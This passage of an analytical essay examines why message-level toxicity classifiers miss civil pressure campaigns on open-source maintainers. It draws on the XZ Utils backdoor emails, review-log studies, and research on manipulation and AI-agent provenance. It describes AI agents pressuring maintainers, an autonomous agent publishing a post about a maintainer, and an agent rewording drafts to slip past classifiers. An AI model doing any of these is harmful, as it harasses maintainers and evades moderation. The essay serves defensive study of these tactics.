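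The rule is harder to apply to a sincere public campaign. Suppose the organiser of a family-history society finds that the program can't read the society's records, which all use slash dates. The organiser publishes an article titled "Help us get slash dates", links to the closed pull request and asks readers to comment politely. Within two days, 300 people do, 240 of them from GitHub accounts created for the purpose.

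These people would fail most of the tests for independence. Their accounts are new, they have no history in the project, many copy a sentence from the article, they arrive together, and most will never return. But they are real people with real records, and they look so alike because they are responding to the same article. XZ Utils also attracted many newcomers after news of the backdoor came out. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 users who interacted with the project in that period, only five of whom had been active in the phase just before.

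The campaign counts as canvassing under Wikipedia's rule because it is large, its message is one-sided, and its audience consists mostly of people with the same problem. It meets only the rule's transparency criterion. That classification makes sense on Wikipedia, but a maintainer isn't bound by a headcount and doesn't have to disqualify anyone. Because the campaign is open, the maintainer can read the article and allow for the campaign's other faults. The 300 comments show that a sizeable group needs the feature, although they aren't a survey of all users and the commenters may never have heard that 03/04 is ambiguous.

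The workload remains a problem, since writing 300 replies at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The maintainer could ask the organiser to add the reason for the refusal to the article and to send readers to a feature request, where they can leave a thumbs-up instead of a comment. The maintainer would still learn how many people want slash dates. If the organiser refuses and keeps sending people to comment on the closed pull request, the organiser is relying on the workload to change the maintainer's mind.

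## Why scoring each message alone misses these tactics

The organiser of the family-history campaign asked readers to comment politely, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass nearly all of the 300 comments. It would also pass 300 comments from sockpuppets if whoever ran them stayed polite. The argument that message-level scoring misses non-toxic pressure has four premises and a conclusion:

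1. The classifier sees one message at a time.
2. It has learned to find hostile wording.
3. Each message in the campaign is civil.
4. The harm comes from repetition, timing, audience or falsehood.
5. So no message scores above the threshold.

### One message at a time

Toxicity classifiers are commonly used to score each message alone. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plugin that sends each comment on a website to Perspective and, by default, rejects any that scores above 0.8. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the plugin skips the check.

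Suppose one contributor writes "Any news on this?" after three weeks of silence, and another writes the same four words every day after a clear refusal. A program that receives only the text has to give all of these messages the same score. A better classifier wouldn't help if it also saw only the text, because the text doesn't show how often the contributor has asked or whether a maintainer has already refused.

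Scoring each message alone also misses tactics that play to an audience or rely on falsehood, because the same words can be honest or deceptive. "I've reviewed the code and found nothing wrong" is useful from an independent reviewer but deceptive if the code's author posts it from a second account. "This leaves a critical vulnerability open" may be a useful warning or a fabrication, and the classifier has no way to check.

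The fourth premise is weaker for insinuations about motive. The wording of "I can see why you'd be protective of it" itself suggests a motive for the maintainer, so software could be trained to detect the insinuation in a single message. It still couldn't determine whether the insinuation was fair.

### What the software has learned to find

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns from labels without the written policy behind them, so it has to infer that policy.

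Toxicity labels for software discussions can apply to individual words. For *ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023), two people marked the words responsible for toxicity in 3,757 code-review comments that earlier annotators had judged toxic. In "Yeah that sucked, fixed done", they marked "sucked", although the writer may well have been criticising their own mistake. A model trained on these marks found the offending words with an F1 score of 0.88, a measure that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. An annotator would have no words to mark in a message like "Just checking in again!"

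Classifiers also struggle with toxic comments that lack strong words. Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, note that detectors often miss cynicism and entitlement. They tested a classifier based on a politeness score and Perspective's toxicity score. On GitHub issue comments, it had a precision of 85% but a recall of only 46%, so it missed more than half of the comments people had labelled toxic. Adding measures of sentiment, writing style and moral language helped, but their best F1 score on issue comments was only about 0.65.

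Language models respond to more than individual words, so the second premise is less true of them. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (Mishra and Chatterjee, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,597 issue comments, and the model found 96 of the 102 toxic ones. It also flagged 100 comments that people had labelled harmless, some of which contained no offensive language, such as one telling a user "You have nobody to blame but yourself." Mishra and Chatterjee attribute 46 of the errors to mistakes in the human labels. The six toxic comments that the model missed were mostly arrogant or passive-aggressive. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the test shows that a model can detect unpleasantness in a single comment that contains no swear words.

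### What moderation services score

The main services publish lists of what they score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model with 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories, including personal information and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

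Microsoft's *Harm categories* covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades text in each from 0 to 7. Its example of hate at level 2 is "I hate you", so a courteous reminder would likely score lower than that.

Relentless follow-ups come closest to the harassment category. But OpenAI defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language", so it depends on the language. Mistral mentions "persistent harassment", but only when it is based on a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Microsoft lists harassment and bullying under hate.

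A blunt remark about a maintainer's motives might also count as harassment. According to the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, Perspective can score attacks on the author of a post or on another commenter. "You closed this because you're a coward" would probably score highly on one of these measures, but the sympathetic remark about being protective probably wouldn't.

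None of the published categories covers citing a rule that doesn't apply or inventing a crowd of supporters. Microsoft also offers Task Adherence, which checks whether AI agents are following their users' instructions. It wouldn't necessarily help a maintainer, because an agent whose operator told it to get a change merged is following instructions when it keeps pressing.

Perspective will also shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the Discourse forum software, users discuss replacing it with general language models. A language model can follow a broader definition than Perspective's, but someone has to write that definition,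 and a forum that asks only about toxicity will miss much the same messages as before.

### How civil were the XZ emails?

The third premise isn't entirely true of the XZ campaign, because a strict filter might have caught the emails containing "doesn't care" and "choke your repo".

A filter for incivility might have caught more. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of uncivil tones that includes impatience, with the example "Issue not fixed in 30 days? Must be gone!" Kumar's "Over 1 month and no closer to being merged" is fairly similar.

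It is less clear that a flag would have helped. Those two emails came after Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan, and Collin could see for himself that Kumar was rude. Ens's email about Collin's mental health would probably have passed, and if Kumar's emails had been blocked, Ens might have looked like an ordinary, considerate user.

A filter would have been even less likely to flag Jia Tan, who gained from the pressure. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) measured the sentiment of the issues that Jia Tan opened on GitHub and sorted the issues by writing style in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*. One group, found mainly in early 2023, was mostly positive. Most of the issues with negative sentiment came later, when Jia Tan was already publishing releases.

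### Adding up the scores

The obvious fix is to combine the message scores. In an invented example, a contributor sends six pressuring messages that each score 0.2. Each score is well below a threshold of 0.7, but they add up to 1.2.

The toxicity scores of harmless messages also add up. Sixty friendly comments scored at 0.05 each total 3.0, so a project that flags high totals would mostly flag its busiest contributors.

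Averaging the scores removes the effect of volume, and in this example it separates the pressure from the friendly comments. But it fails when people argue frankly about code. Ten blunt technical comments, such as "No, this is wrong and it breaks the build", might score 0.25 each. They would then average higher than the pressuring messages, even though they are a normal part of the work.

A more mathematical repair treats each score as the probability that a message is toxic and calculates the chance that at least one of them is. For the six pressuring messages, that is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74, which is just above the threshold. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when one person wrote all the messages. Even if they were, the other two threads would score higher:

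| Thread | Highest score | Average | Total | Chance that at least one is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pressuring messages | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| 60 friendly messages | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 blunt technical messages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.94 |

The blunt technical thread scores higher than the pressuring one in every column. Any threshold low enough to flag the pressure would therefore also flag the technical argument, whichever method the project chose. Another formula might work for these particular numbers, but it would still combine measures of rudeness, which don't capture whether the maintainer had already said no.

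Real detectors make similar mistakes. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) tested ToxiShield, a recent detector for software developers' messages, on 5,000 human-checked GitHub conversations. Its F1 score for toxic conversations was only 0.148. ToxiShield often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording without considering the surrounding discussion.

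### A large model that missed half

Rahman and colleagues also tested Nemotron-3-Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had already labelled. It found only 101 of the 202 toxic conversations (50% recall), but it flagged none of the 696 non-toxic ones (100% precision). Scoring messages in isolation can't explain the toxic conversations it missed, because the model was given conversations rather than single messages.

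For their main study, Rahman and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, and gave it a definition of toxicity tailored to GitHub. On the same 898 conversations, it was correct about 90% of the time, slightly more often than Nemotron. To find its mistakes without rereading everything, they built a "validator".

The small model labels each conversation as toxic or not and gives it eight scores from 0 to 10. These include scores for hostility towards a person, hostility towards code or procedures, subtle criticism, and escalation, which means growing tension without overt insults, slurs or profanity. The validator uses only the eight scores to predict whether the model's label is wrong. People then review the conversations it flags.

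The validator is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Rahman and colleagues trained it by comparing the model's labels with the human ones. It caught 69% of the model's errors in conversations held back from training. Relying on the model's stated confidence caught 14% at best, because the model often stated high confidence in wrong labels.

Rahman and colleagues then calculated how much each of the eight scores contributed to the validator's predictions, as a share of 1. Escalation contributed 0.373, subtle criticism 0.249, and hostility towards a person only 0.039. So the model was usually right about open hostility, and its labels were least reliable when tension built up indirectly. Escalation helps to predict where the model will make mistakes, but these figures don't mean that it makes a conversation toxic.

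The method showed the same weakness on 124,757 newer conversations. The validator flagged 1,874 for review, and reviewers changed 169 of the labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The toxic conversations the model had missed tended to be longer. Reviewers also checked 4,800 conversations that the model had called non-toxic and the validator had not flagged, and found four more toxic ones. Three of these involved a disagreement over an issue or pull request that had closed without being resolved, which sounds like a contribution dispute, though four cases are too few to show a pattern.

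This is only indirect evidence about non-toxic pressure, because the study measures toxicity. Its reviewers looked for rude, dismissive or hostile language. They might well have labelled a month of courteous follow-ups non-toxic, and a model that gave the same label would have counted as correct. Some of the 696 conversations that Nemotron cleared could contain pressure. Still, a model that misses half of the conversations people recognise as toxic seems unlikely to detect pressure reliably unless someone specifies what to look for.

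### Models that read the whole thread

One possible objection is that message-level scoring is out of date. Newer models can read a whole thread and follow written instructions, so a project could give one the definition of non-toxic pressure and ask whether the thread fits.

The best results supporting this objection come from Imran and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a GitHub conversation would turn toxic. They gave a language model only the comments before the first toxic one. The model first summarised how the participants were treating each other, then used the summary to estimate the probability of toxicity. On 159 threads that later turned toxic and 207 that didn't, the better of two models had a precision of 0.945, a recall of 0.862 and an F1 score of 0.901. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) used an earlier version of this approach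 and reached 0.70 on a different mix of threads.

The method depends on a well-chosen threshold. It worked best when it flagged threads with an estimated probability of at least 0.3, and raising the threshold to 0.5 cut recall to 0.478. On 308 threads from another collection, the F1 score was lower but still respectable, at 0.797.

Imran and colleagues also found that polite phrases like "Would you mind" or "I'm terribly sorry, but" can signal that a conversation is starting to go wrong. A classifier based on hostile words would miss these, while a model that processes the whole thread can detect that they come in the middle of an argument. One of the summaries describes participants using past interactions to question each other's motives, so such a model can detect something close to a motive insinuation.

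But every positive example in this test is a thread that eventually became toxic. If the slash-date contributor stays courteous until the maintainer gives in, the thread never reaches the event the model is meant to predict. The summaries also deliberately leave out technical claims. That makes sense for predicting a quarrel, but it makes pressure much harder to recognise, because a follow-up with a new and relevant test result differs from an empty one only in its technical content.

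A project could avoid both problems by writing its own policy for a model to apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a written policy and a message or full chat, and output whether the policy applies and why. The policy could ask whether the maintainer had already refused and whether each later message added a reason. OpenAI warns that these models can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Its published tests cover general moderation, so they don't show how well the models would recognise a pressure campaign.

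Scoring each message alone can still catch some civil manipulation if the detector is trained on manipulation instead of toxicity. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines AI assistants that exploit customers' vulnerabilities, for example by flattering people who know little about a subject or citing authority to them. A detector trained to spot this was right 78.8% of the time when it saw only the assistant's reply, and 81.5% when it also saw the customer's message. But one extra message is much less context than a month-long thread, and an AI assistant's tactics with customers may not resemble a contributor's with maintainers.

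The classifier in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) did much worse, agreeing with the correct labels little more often than chance would predict. To show users which manipulative tactics an AI agent was using, the researchers relied instead on the agent's own record of its plan. A maintainer can't do that, because the agent's operator holds that record.

Language models also have trouble with implicit hostility. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of implicit hate speech, which attacks a group without using slurs. Standard classifiers did worse on it than on explicit hate, and GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, often misread hateful metaphors. Current models may do better. But the review also describes researchers who trained a language model to write implicitly toxic text that standard classifiers would miss. An AI agent could more simply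 score its own drafts with a public classifier and reword any that came close to the threshold.

The objection is therefore right about repetition. A model that reads the whole thread can detect that the maintainer refused on Monday and that the six messages since then have added nothing. It does less well with audience and falsehood, because the thread may not contain the facts it needs. No model could have told from the text of the OpenJS emails whether the vulnerabilities existed. Similarly, a thread with eight supporters doesn't show that the contributor recruited six of them by private message.

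## Signals in the whole conversation and in review logs

Software can count the days between reminders, or the requests that follow a refusal, without judging anyone's tone. A person or a language model still has to interpret what people wrote to detect some of the more useful signals in a thread.

Suppose the maintainer in the slash-date dispute closes the pull request on 1 March because of the upkeep. The contributor asks for another look on 3 March, and on 8 March posts a test in which the program correctly works out one file's date format. The maintainer replies on 9 March that many files contain only ambiguous dates, so the answer is still no. The contributor asks for news on 11 and 13 March, and on 14 March writes, "I can see why you'd be protective of your own date reader." On 15 March the maintainer gives in and merges the change.

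| Signal | How to compute it | Result here | Tactic it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between follow-ups | Days from each of the contributor's messages to the next | 5, 3, 2, 1 | Relentless follow-ups |
| Requests repeated after a decision | Requests for the same outcome since the latest refusal | 2 | Relentless follow-ups, appeals to norms |
| New technical content | Share of the contributor's messages with a relevant fact, test or piece of code that is new to the thread | 1 of 5 | Relentless follow-ups |
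| Shift from the change to the person | Share of messages about the maintainer, before and after the latest refusal | 0 of 2, then 1 of 3 | Motive insinuations |
| Concessions without new reasons | Share of the maintainer's concessions that follow no new reason since the last refusal | 1 of 1 | Any tactic that works |

With rallying, the follow-ups may come from several people, so a program can instead measure the gaps between all the messages that press for the same outcome, whoever sent them. This shows how much pressure the maintainer is under, but not whether the senders are working together.

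### Problems with the counts

Only the gaps can be calculated from the timestamps alone. To count repeated requests, a program first has to find the decision. GitHub records when somebody closes a pull request or formally requests changes, but many maintainers refuse in an ordinary comment. Without a decision, the count stays at zero, which is right for a contributor who is still waiting for a first review.

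The program also has to recognise the same request in different words. Copied text is easy to match, but an AI agent can reword every reminder, so the program would have to compare what the messages ask for. Citing the code of conduct again after the conduct team has ruled is also a repeated request, even if the contributor quotes a different sentence.

Technical content could be measured crudely by checking for code, file names and error messages that haven't appeared in the thread before. Qiu and colleagues found some support for this in code reviews, where "test", "file" and "line" were typical of non-toxic reviews and "you" was the word most typical of toxic ones. But a contributor can keep posting new test results that have nothing to do with the maintainer's objection, so somebody still has to judge whether they are relevant.

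Counting "you" is also a crude way to detect a shift towards the person. Imran and colleagues found second-person words in about 61% of the comments where GitHub discussions began to go wrong, but also in about 44% of ordinary comments. Qiu and colleagues found "could you" more often in non-toxic reviews, because it is a polite way to ask for something.

Concessions are the hardest to interpret. The maintainer in the example may have merged the change because of the pressure, or because a colleague offered to look after the feature. If the colleague made that offer outside the thread, the thread would show the concession but not the reason for it.

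### Timing the XZ emails

Lasse Collin received a series of pressing emails before he made Jia Tan a co-maintainer of XZ Utils. The dates in the table below come from Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. The table omits Dennis Ens's neutral enquiry of 19 May and combines Jigar Kumar's first two complaints, sent a day apart, into one entry. The last column shows how many times "you" or "your" refers to Collin in the passages Cox quotes.

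| Date in 2022 | Sender | Days since the previous email | "You" or "your" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Kumar | – | 0 |
| 27 May | Kumar | 35 | 0 |
| 7 June | Kumar | 11 | 0 |
| 14 June | Kumar | 7 | 5 |
| 21 June | Ens | 7 | 3 |
| 22 June | Kumar | 1 | 0 |

The gaps shrink from five weeks to one day, which looks like steadily growing pressure. The emails also turn towards Collin personally in mid-June. But the word count misses the email of 7 June, where Kumar wrote that "the current maintainer" had lost interest, because the only "you" in that passage referred to Ens.

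The gaps between emails shrink steadily only if one leaves out the email of 19 May, which Przymus and Durieux label as pressure for more maintainers. With it, the gaps are 27, 8, 11, 7, 7 and 1 days. Kumar's emails alone are 35, 11, 7 and 8 days apart. A program that checked only the patch's thread would have found three of the emails, 35 and 26 days apart. The acceleration is clear only if the program combines emails from two senders and more than one thread.

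Even the neat version proves little. If these five gaps were put in random order, there would be about a 1 in 60 chance that no gap would be longer than the one before it. A site monitoring 6,000 harmless disputes with similar gaps would therefore expect about 100 to show this pattern by chance. Hindsight also influences which emails people count as pressure.

Gaps can also shrink for innocent reasons. A contributor may have a deadline, or a maintainer's replies may prompt more frequent messages, and Collin replied on 19 May and 8 June. Conversely, an agent on a fixed three-day schedule would show no acceleration. Researchers would need to compare many pressure campaigns with ordinary disputes of similar length to find out whether shrinking gaps indicate pressure.

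The other signals give mixed results on XZ. Collin never clearly refused to promote Jia Tan, so a count of requests after a refusal would stay at zero. Between 19 May and 29 June, Collin did go from suggesting a bigger role for Jia Tan to calling him almost a co-maintainer, and the emails in between gave no new technical reason for the change. But Jia Tan was also helping Collin in private, and most of that help didn't appear on the mailing list.

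Welsh and colleagues were also short of data, because the accounts that pressed Collin had left few messages to analyse. They propose combining changes in the code with social signals, such as an account's support for one contributor and its lack of other activity in the project. Their system would flag a source file for closer inspection if one developer's influence over the file and the relationships among its developers both changed by more than a set amount.

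Welsh and colleagues illustrate the idea with Jia Tan, who changed about 132 lines each time he edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. But Collin's edits varied widely in size, with a standard deviation of 249 lines, so a single 132-line edit would have been unremarkable. They say the thresholds would have to come from monitoring normal behaviour. Their paper proposes research and doesn't test how many false alarms the system would raise.

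### Google's review logs

Detecting conflict from logs, without analysing the wording of any message, began with Egelman and colleagues at Google. They interviewed 14 developers, who described spending extra time on a review when they met pushback. Google's tools already recorded much of this activity, so the researchers turned it into three measures:

- **Rounds of review:** the number of times the author or a reviewer sent a batch of comments. The cut-off was 9, and the median review had 3.
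- **Active reviewing time:** the time reviewers spent viewing, commenting on or working on the change. The cut-off was 48 minutes and the median was 4.
- **Active shepherding time:** the time the author spent on the change between asking for a review and merging it. The cut-off was 112 minutes and the median was 13.

Each cut-off marks roughly the top tenth of reviews at the company. A review that reached any of them got a flag.

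To test the flags, Egelman and colleagues surveyed developers, 1,317 of whom completed at least the first part. Of these, 606 rated a review of their own code for five feelings, including frustration and a sense that the reviewer had withheld approval for too long. The researchers report recall of 93% to 100% and precision of 6% to 11%, though their detailed results include one lower recall, 87%, for reluctance to submit similar changes. The flags therefore caught nearly all the reviews that had frustrated the developers whose code was reviewed, but only about one in nine flagged reviews had caused frustration.

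The recall figures are probably too high, because Egelman and colleagues chose mostly flagged reviews for the survey. They expect recall to be lower across all of Google's reviews. Among authors whose reviews had no flags, 7% still reported at least one of the five feelings, compared with 49% of those whose reviews had all three flags.

Back-and-forth seems to matter more than time. If a review had many rounds and a long reviewing time, the odds that its author was frustrated were 21 times those for an unflagged review. With a long shepherding time as well, the odds were 45 times as high. But when both times were long and there were few rounds, authors were not significantly more likely to report pushback than in an unflagged review. Developers apparently don't mind working on a change for hours if the reviewer tells them everything at once. Maintainers may similarly mind one long objection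 less than eleven short reminders, though the study didn't cover that.

A nitpicking reviewer and a nagging author can produce the same number of rounds, so the total can't show which of them is the problem. Counting each person's messages separately, and starting a new count when the maintainer refuses, would help. Egelman and colleagues say that nobody should use their measures to report reviews to management or human resources, or as a substitute for human judgement.

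### The same method on GitHub

Qiu and colleagues tested whether Google's method also worked on public projects. They surveyed people who had taken part in GitHub pull requests with 10 to 50 comments and collected 201 threads with pushback and 323 without. They then trained new classifiers on these threads, because Google's cut-offs wouldn't necessarily suit open source.

GitHub's public records are much less detailed than Google's logs, so the researchers had to count comments instead of rounds and replace active shepherding time with the time from the first post to the last comment. A contributor who goes on holiday for two weeks therefore looks the same on this second measure as one who spends two weeks rewriting the code. The researchers also had to leave out active reviewing time, the most useful of the three measures at Google.

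To compare classifiers without choosing one threshold, Qiu and colleagues tried many thresholds and plotted precision against recall. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across different levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of real cases in the data, which is 0.38 (201 out of 524) in the open-source set.

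| Task | Chance | Logs only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback at Google | 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| Pushback on GitHub | 0.38 | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| Toxicity in GitHub code reviews | 0.33 | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.871 |
| Toxicity in GitHub issues | 0.33 | 0.516 | 0.907 | 0.895 |

The log classifier's score for finding pushback fell from 0.693 at Google to 0.445 on GitHub, not far above chance. The text classifier did no better on GitHub, and combining the two made no significant difference. Adding logs to text helped only with toxic code reviews, where the score rose from 0.844 to 0.871.

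The text classifier did poorly partly because the survey labels it was trained on applied to whole threads, so every comment in a thread with pushback counted as pushback, even "Thanks for the fix". When the researchers used the passages that people had complained about, its score rose to 0.534, still much lower than its score at Google.

The text classifier also missed some polite messages in the toxicity tests. One began with "Please" and called the thread "so problematic", then told the maintainer to "get this PR closed ASAP". Others were sarcastic or entitled without using strong words. Logs might help catch such messages, but these logs contained only the length of the discussion and the number of comments. Neither shows whether the maintainer had already refused or whether the latest comment added anything.

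The researchers also classified discussions only after they had ended. A maintainer who wants help on the fifth day of a dispute can't know how long it will last, so a live tool would have to work with the days and comments so far.

### Forecasting trouble from summaries

Language models can use the order of events in a thread as well as its length. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (March 2025) tried to forecast toxicity from the comments that came before it. The paper defines a *derailment point* as the comment where a discussion turns away from its purpose and becomes negative.

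This was the earlier version of the method that Imran and colleagues use, in which a language model estimates the risk from its own "summary of conversation dynamics". The instructions for the summary cover the main elements of the conversation, causes of tension, each person's social stance and tone, and tactics such as rhetorical questions.

The researchers tested this on 127 conversations that derailed and 696 that stayed non-toxic. They left out another 75 toxic conversations because those had turned toxic without warning. With a threshold of 0.5, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.65, for an F1 score of 0.70. CRAFT, an older neural network built for the same task, reached an F1 score of 0.39 at best.

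The model missed 44 of the 127 derailed conversations. In 20 of these, it overlooked or underestimated a subtle sign such as frustration, and in eight the discussion was too long for it to analyse well. It also raised 26 false alarms, five of them after a final comment about the thread being closed or locked. Contribution disputes often begin when a maintainer closes a pull request, so a detector could treat an ordinary refusal as a sign of trouble.

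Imran and colleagues improved the method in December 2025 with shorter, more open instructions, and even the weaker of their two models reached an F1 score of 0.852. They then removed parts of the instructions one at a time to see which mattered. The better model's score fell from 0.901 to 0.831 without the step on changes in tone, and to 0.842 without the step on causes of tension. Removing the steps on people's intentions or their conversational tactics made smaller differences that could have been due to chance. Intentions and tactics seem the most relevant to civil pressure, so a method that forecasts quarrels well may be relying on the wrong evidence for detecting that pressure.

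The derailment points were mostly mild. About 43% of the comments the researchers labelled for tone expressed bitter frustration and 23% impatience, while only 6% were insulting. The first toxic comment typically came three comments after the first derailment point, and within 24 hours in 64% of the threads. But in 40 of the 159 threads, it came more than a week later. The XZ emails were spread over two months, so a tool that checked only the last few days would often have found only one email.

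The same approach could produce a more useful summary for a maintainer under pressure, listing what the contributor asked for, when the maintainer refused, and what each later message added. The summary would keep the technical content. The maintainer could check each item against the thread, which is harder with a bare probability. None of these studies has tested such a summary.

### Manipulation over several turns

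More recent research tries to detect manipulation itself, though mostly outside software projects. *CLAIM* (2025) gives a language model a whole courtroom dialogue and asks whether it contains manipulation, who the main manipulator is and which techniques that person used. Identifying the person responsible is an improvement on scoring the thread as a whole, because either side of a contribution dispute may be applying pressure. But looking for one main manipulator suits a case with a single insistent contributor better than a campaign like the one against Collin, where Kumar and Ens each applied some of the pressure.

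An AI agent that rewords its reminders could get past a detector that relies on particular phrases, and *HRGuard* (2026) includes a way to test for this. Its 1,000 five-turn conversations involve manipulation in relationships, such as financial grooming, and in some of them an AI system has to help a victim interpret repeated pressure. Half keep the original wording, and the other half use different words but have the same correct answers. A detector that does much worse on the reworded half is probably relying on particular phrases. A similar test for messages to maintainers could reword the follow-ups but keep their dates and requests.

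The order of the tactics may also be a signal. *CogManip* (2026) found that manipulative language models in four-turn conversations tended to blur or redefine the issue early. False claims of authority and fabrication were most common in the middle, and emotional blackmail came mainly towards the end. The XZ emails loosely fit this pattern, since Kumar invoked the community in the first exchange and Ens brought up Collin's mental health near the end. But four turns with a chatbot are very different from two months on a mailing list, and a contributor can easily start with the emotional appeal.

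Experiments on AI systems also show how to measure concessions properly. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), an AI agent answers a question, and a simulated user then pressures it to change its answer. The user either applies one type of pressure with increasing strength over three turns or repeats the same statement over five turns. In a control version, the user repeats a neutral request over three turns. The first part of the study includes about 23,000 conversations. Afterwards, the researchers ask the agent whether the user's message changed its answer, and why.

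*Jagged Judges* (2026) uses longer conversations, applying each type of pressure for ten turns and checking whether the answer has changed by the end. This method can reveal a system that resists pressure once but gives in when it is repeated. The paper also tests a persuader that can read the whole conversation and adapt, as an AI agent can adapt to a maintainer's replies.

These experiments were run on AI systems, so they can't show how often human maintainers give in. The neutral control would be useful for studying maintainers too, because people sometimes change their minds just from being asked to look again. Researchers could compare disputes where contributors applied pressure with similar ones where they asked neutrally the same number of times. If maintainers reversed their decisions equally often in both, the extra pressure probably didn't cause the reversals.

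## Agent disclosure and account provenance

A thread's history shows what each account posted and when, but it doesn't show who or what was posting. Suppose three accounts each ask the maintainer to reconsider the slash-date format. They could belong to three users, to one user with three accounts, or to three AI agents with the same operator. *Account provenance* is what anyone can establish about an account's origin, history and controller. If the account may be an agent, there are three separate questions:

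1. Is an AI agent running the account?
2. Who operates the agent?
3. Did the operator direct this particular act?

A "bot" label on a profile shows that software runs the account. The operator may still be anonymous, and may have dictated a comment word for word or never seen it.

### Signs that an agent is at work

Some accounts identify themselves as agents. In early 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests as part of an attack on several organisations' projects. According to Datadog, it claimed to be an AI agent powered by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. A person could make the same claim to look more impressive or to shift the blame.

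A dedicated bot account on GitHub is better evidence that an agent did the work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) notes that GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests under such accounts. But developers can run an agent on their own computers and submit its work under their own names, so an ordinary account doesn't show that a person did the work.

Many tools also leave a *commit trailer*, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code". *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a collection of public code from October 2025. Searching for its bot account alone would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Trailers accounted for nearly all the rest. Nobody knows how many commits had neither trace. Other agents leave signs elsewhere, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely)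 Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Devin's name often appears in branch names.

A commit trailer is evidence about the code, but the pressure on maintainers comes from the comments. A contributor might let an agent write the whole change and then personally write the comments arguing for it.

Writing style can help identify agents when there are no labels. Ghaleb trained a system on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 attributed to people, after removing the agents' names, links and trailers. The system distinguished agents from people with an F1 score of 0.89. Nearly all of the information that identified particular agents came from descriptions and commit messages, and almost none came from the code.

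A detector with that score is good enough for research but risky to use for accusing individuals. Suppose it catches 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of people's, which is roughly what the score implies when the two groups are equal in size. If agents open 400 of a project's 1,000 pull requests, 356 flags are right and 66 are wrong. If they open only 100, 89 flags are right and 99 are wrong, so most of the flagged pull requests come from people. Ghaleb also found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human contained an explicit sign of AI help, so even the training data doesn't cleanly separate people's work from agents'. Style can at best identify the product, not the person operating it.

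### Finding out who is responsible

After the matplotlib dispute, Shambaugh devised a test of who controlled the agent. He asked anyone claiming to be its operator to send him a unique key and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account at that moment. It wouldn't reveal the sender's name or prove that the same person controlled the account when the earlier post went up.

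Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, in which people can't contribute to a project until an existing contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also "denounce" an account, which blocks it. Each project sets its own criteria. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists. A bad reputation can therefore follow an account from one project to another.

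Vouching gives an account standing that can be revoked, but it doesn't establish who controls the account. Jia Tan had a record of useful patches and would probably have easily found someone to vouch for him.

### The matplotlib forensics

Shambaugh's investigation of the agent, MJ Rathbun, is the most thorough public attempt to answer all three questions. Using a method Robert Lehmann suggested, he assembled the agent's GitHub activity into a timeline. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the post about him eight hours into that period.

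Nobody works for 59 hours without sleep, so software was almost certainly doing at least some of the work. But most of that activity came after the post appeared. Anyone who checked at the time would have found only eight hours of it, which a person could easily manage.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have suggested the operator's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly showed when American users were awake. The timeline also doesn't show whether the operator ordered the post, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours and the public record would look the same.

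The operator later came forward anonymously. In the account that Shambaugh published, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" and describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and blog about its work so that the operator could follow along. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

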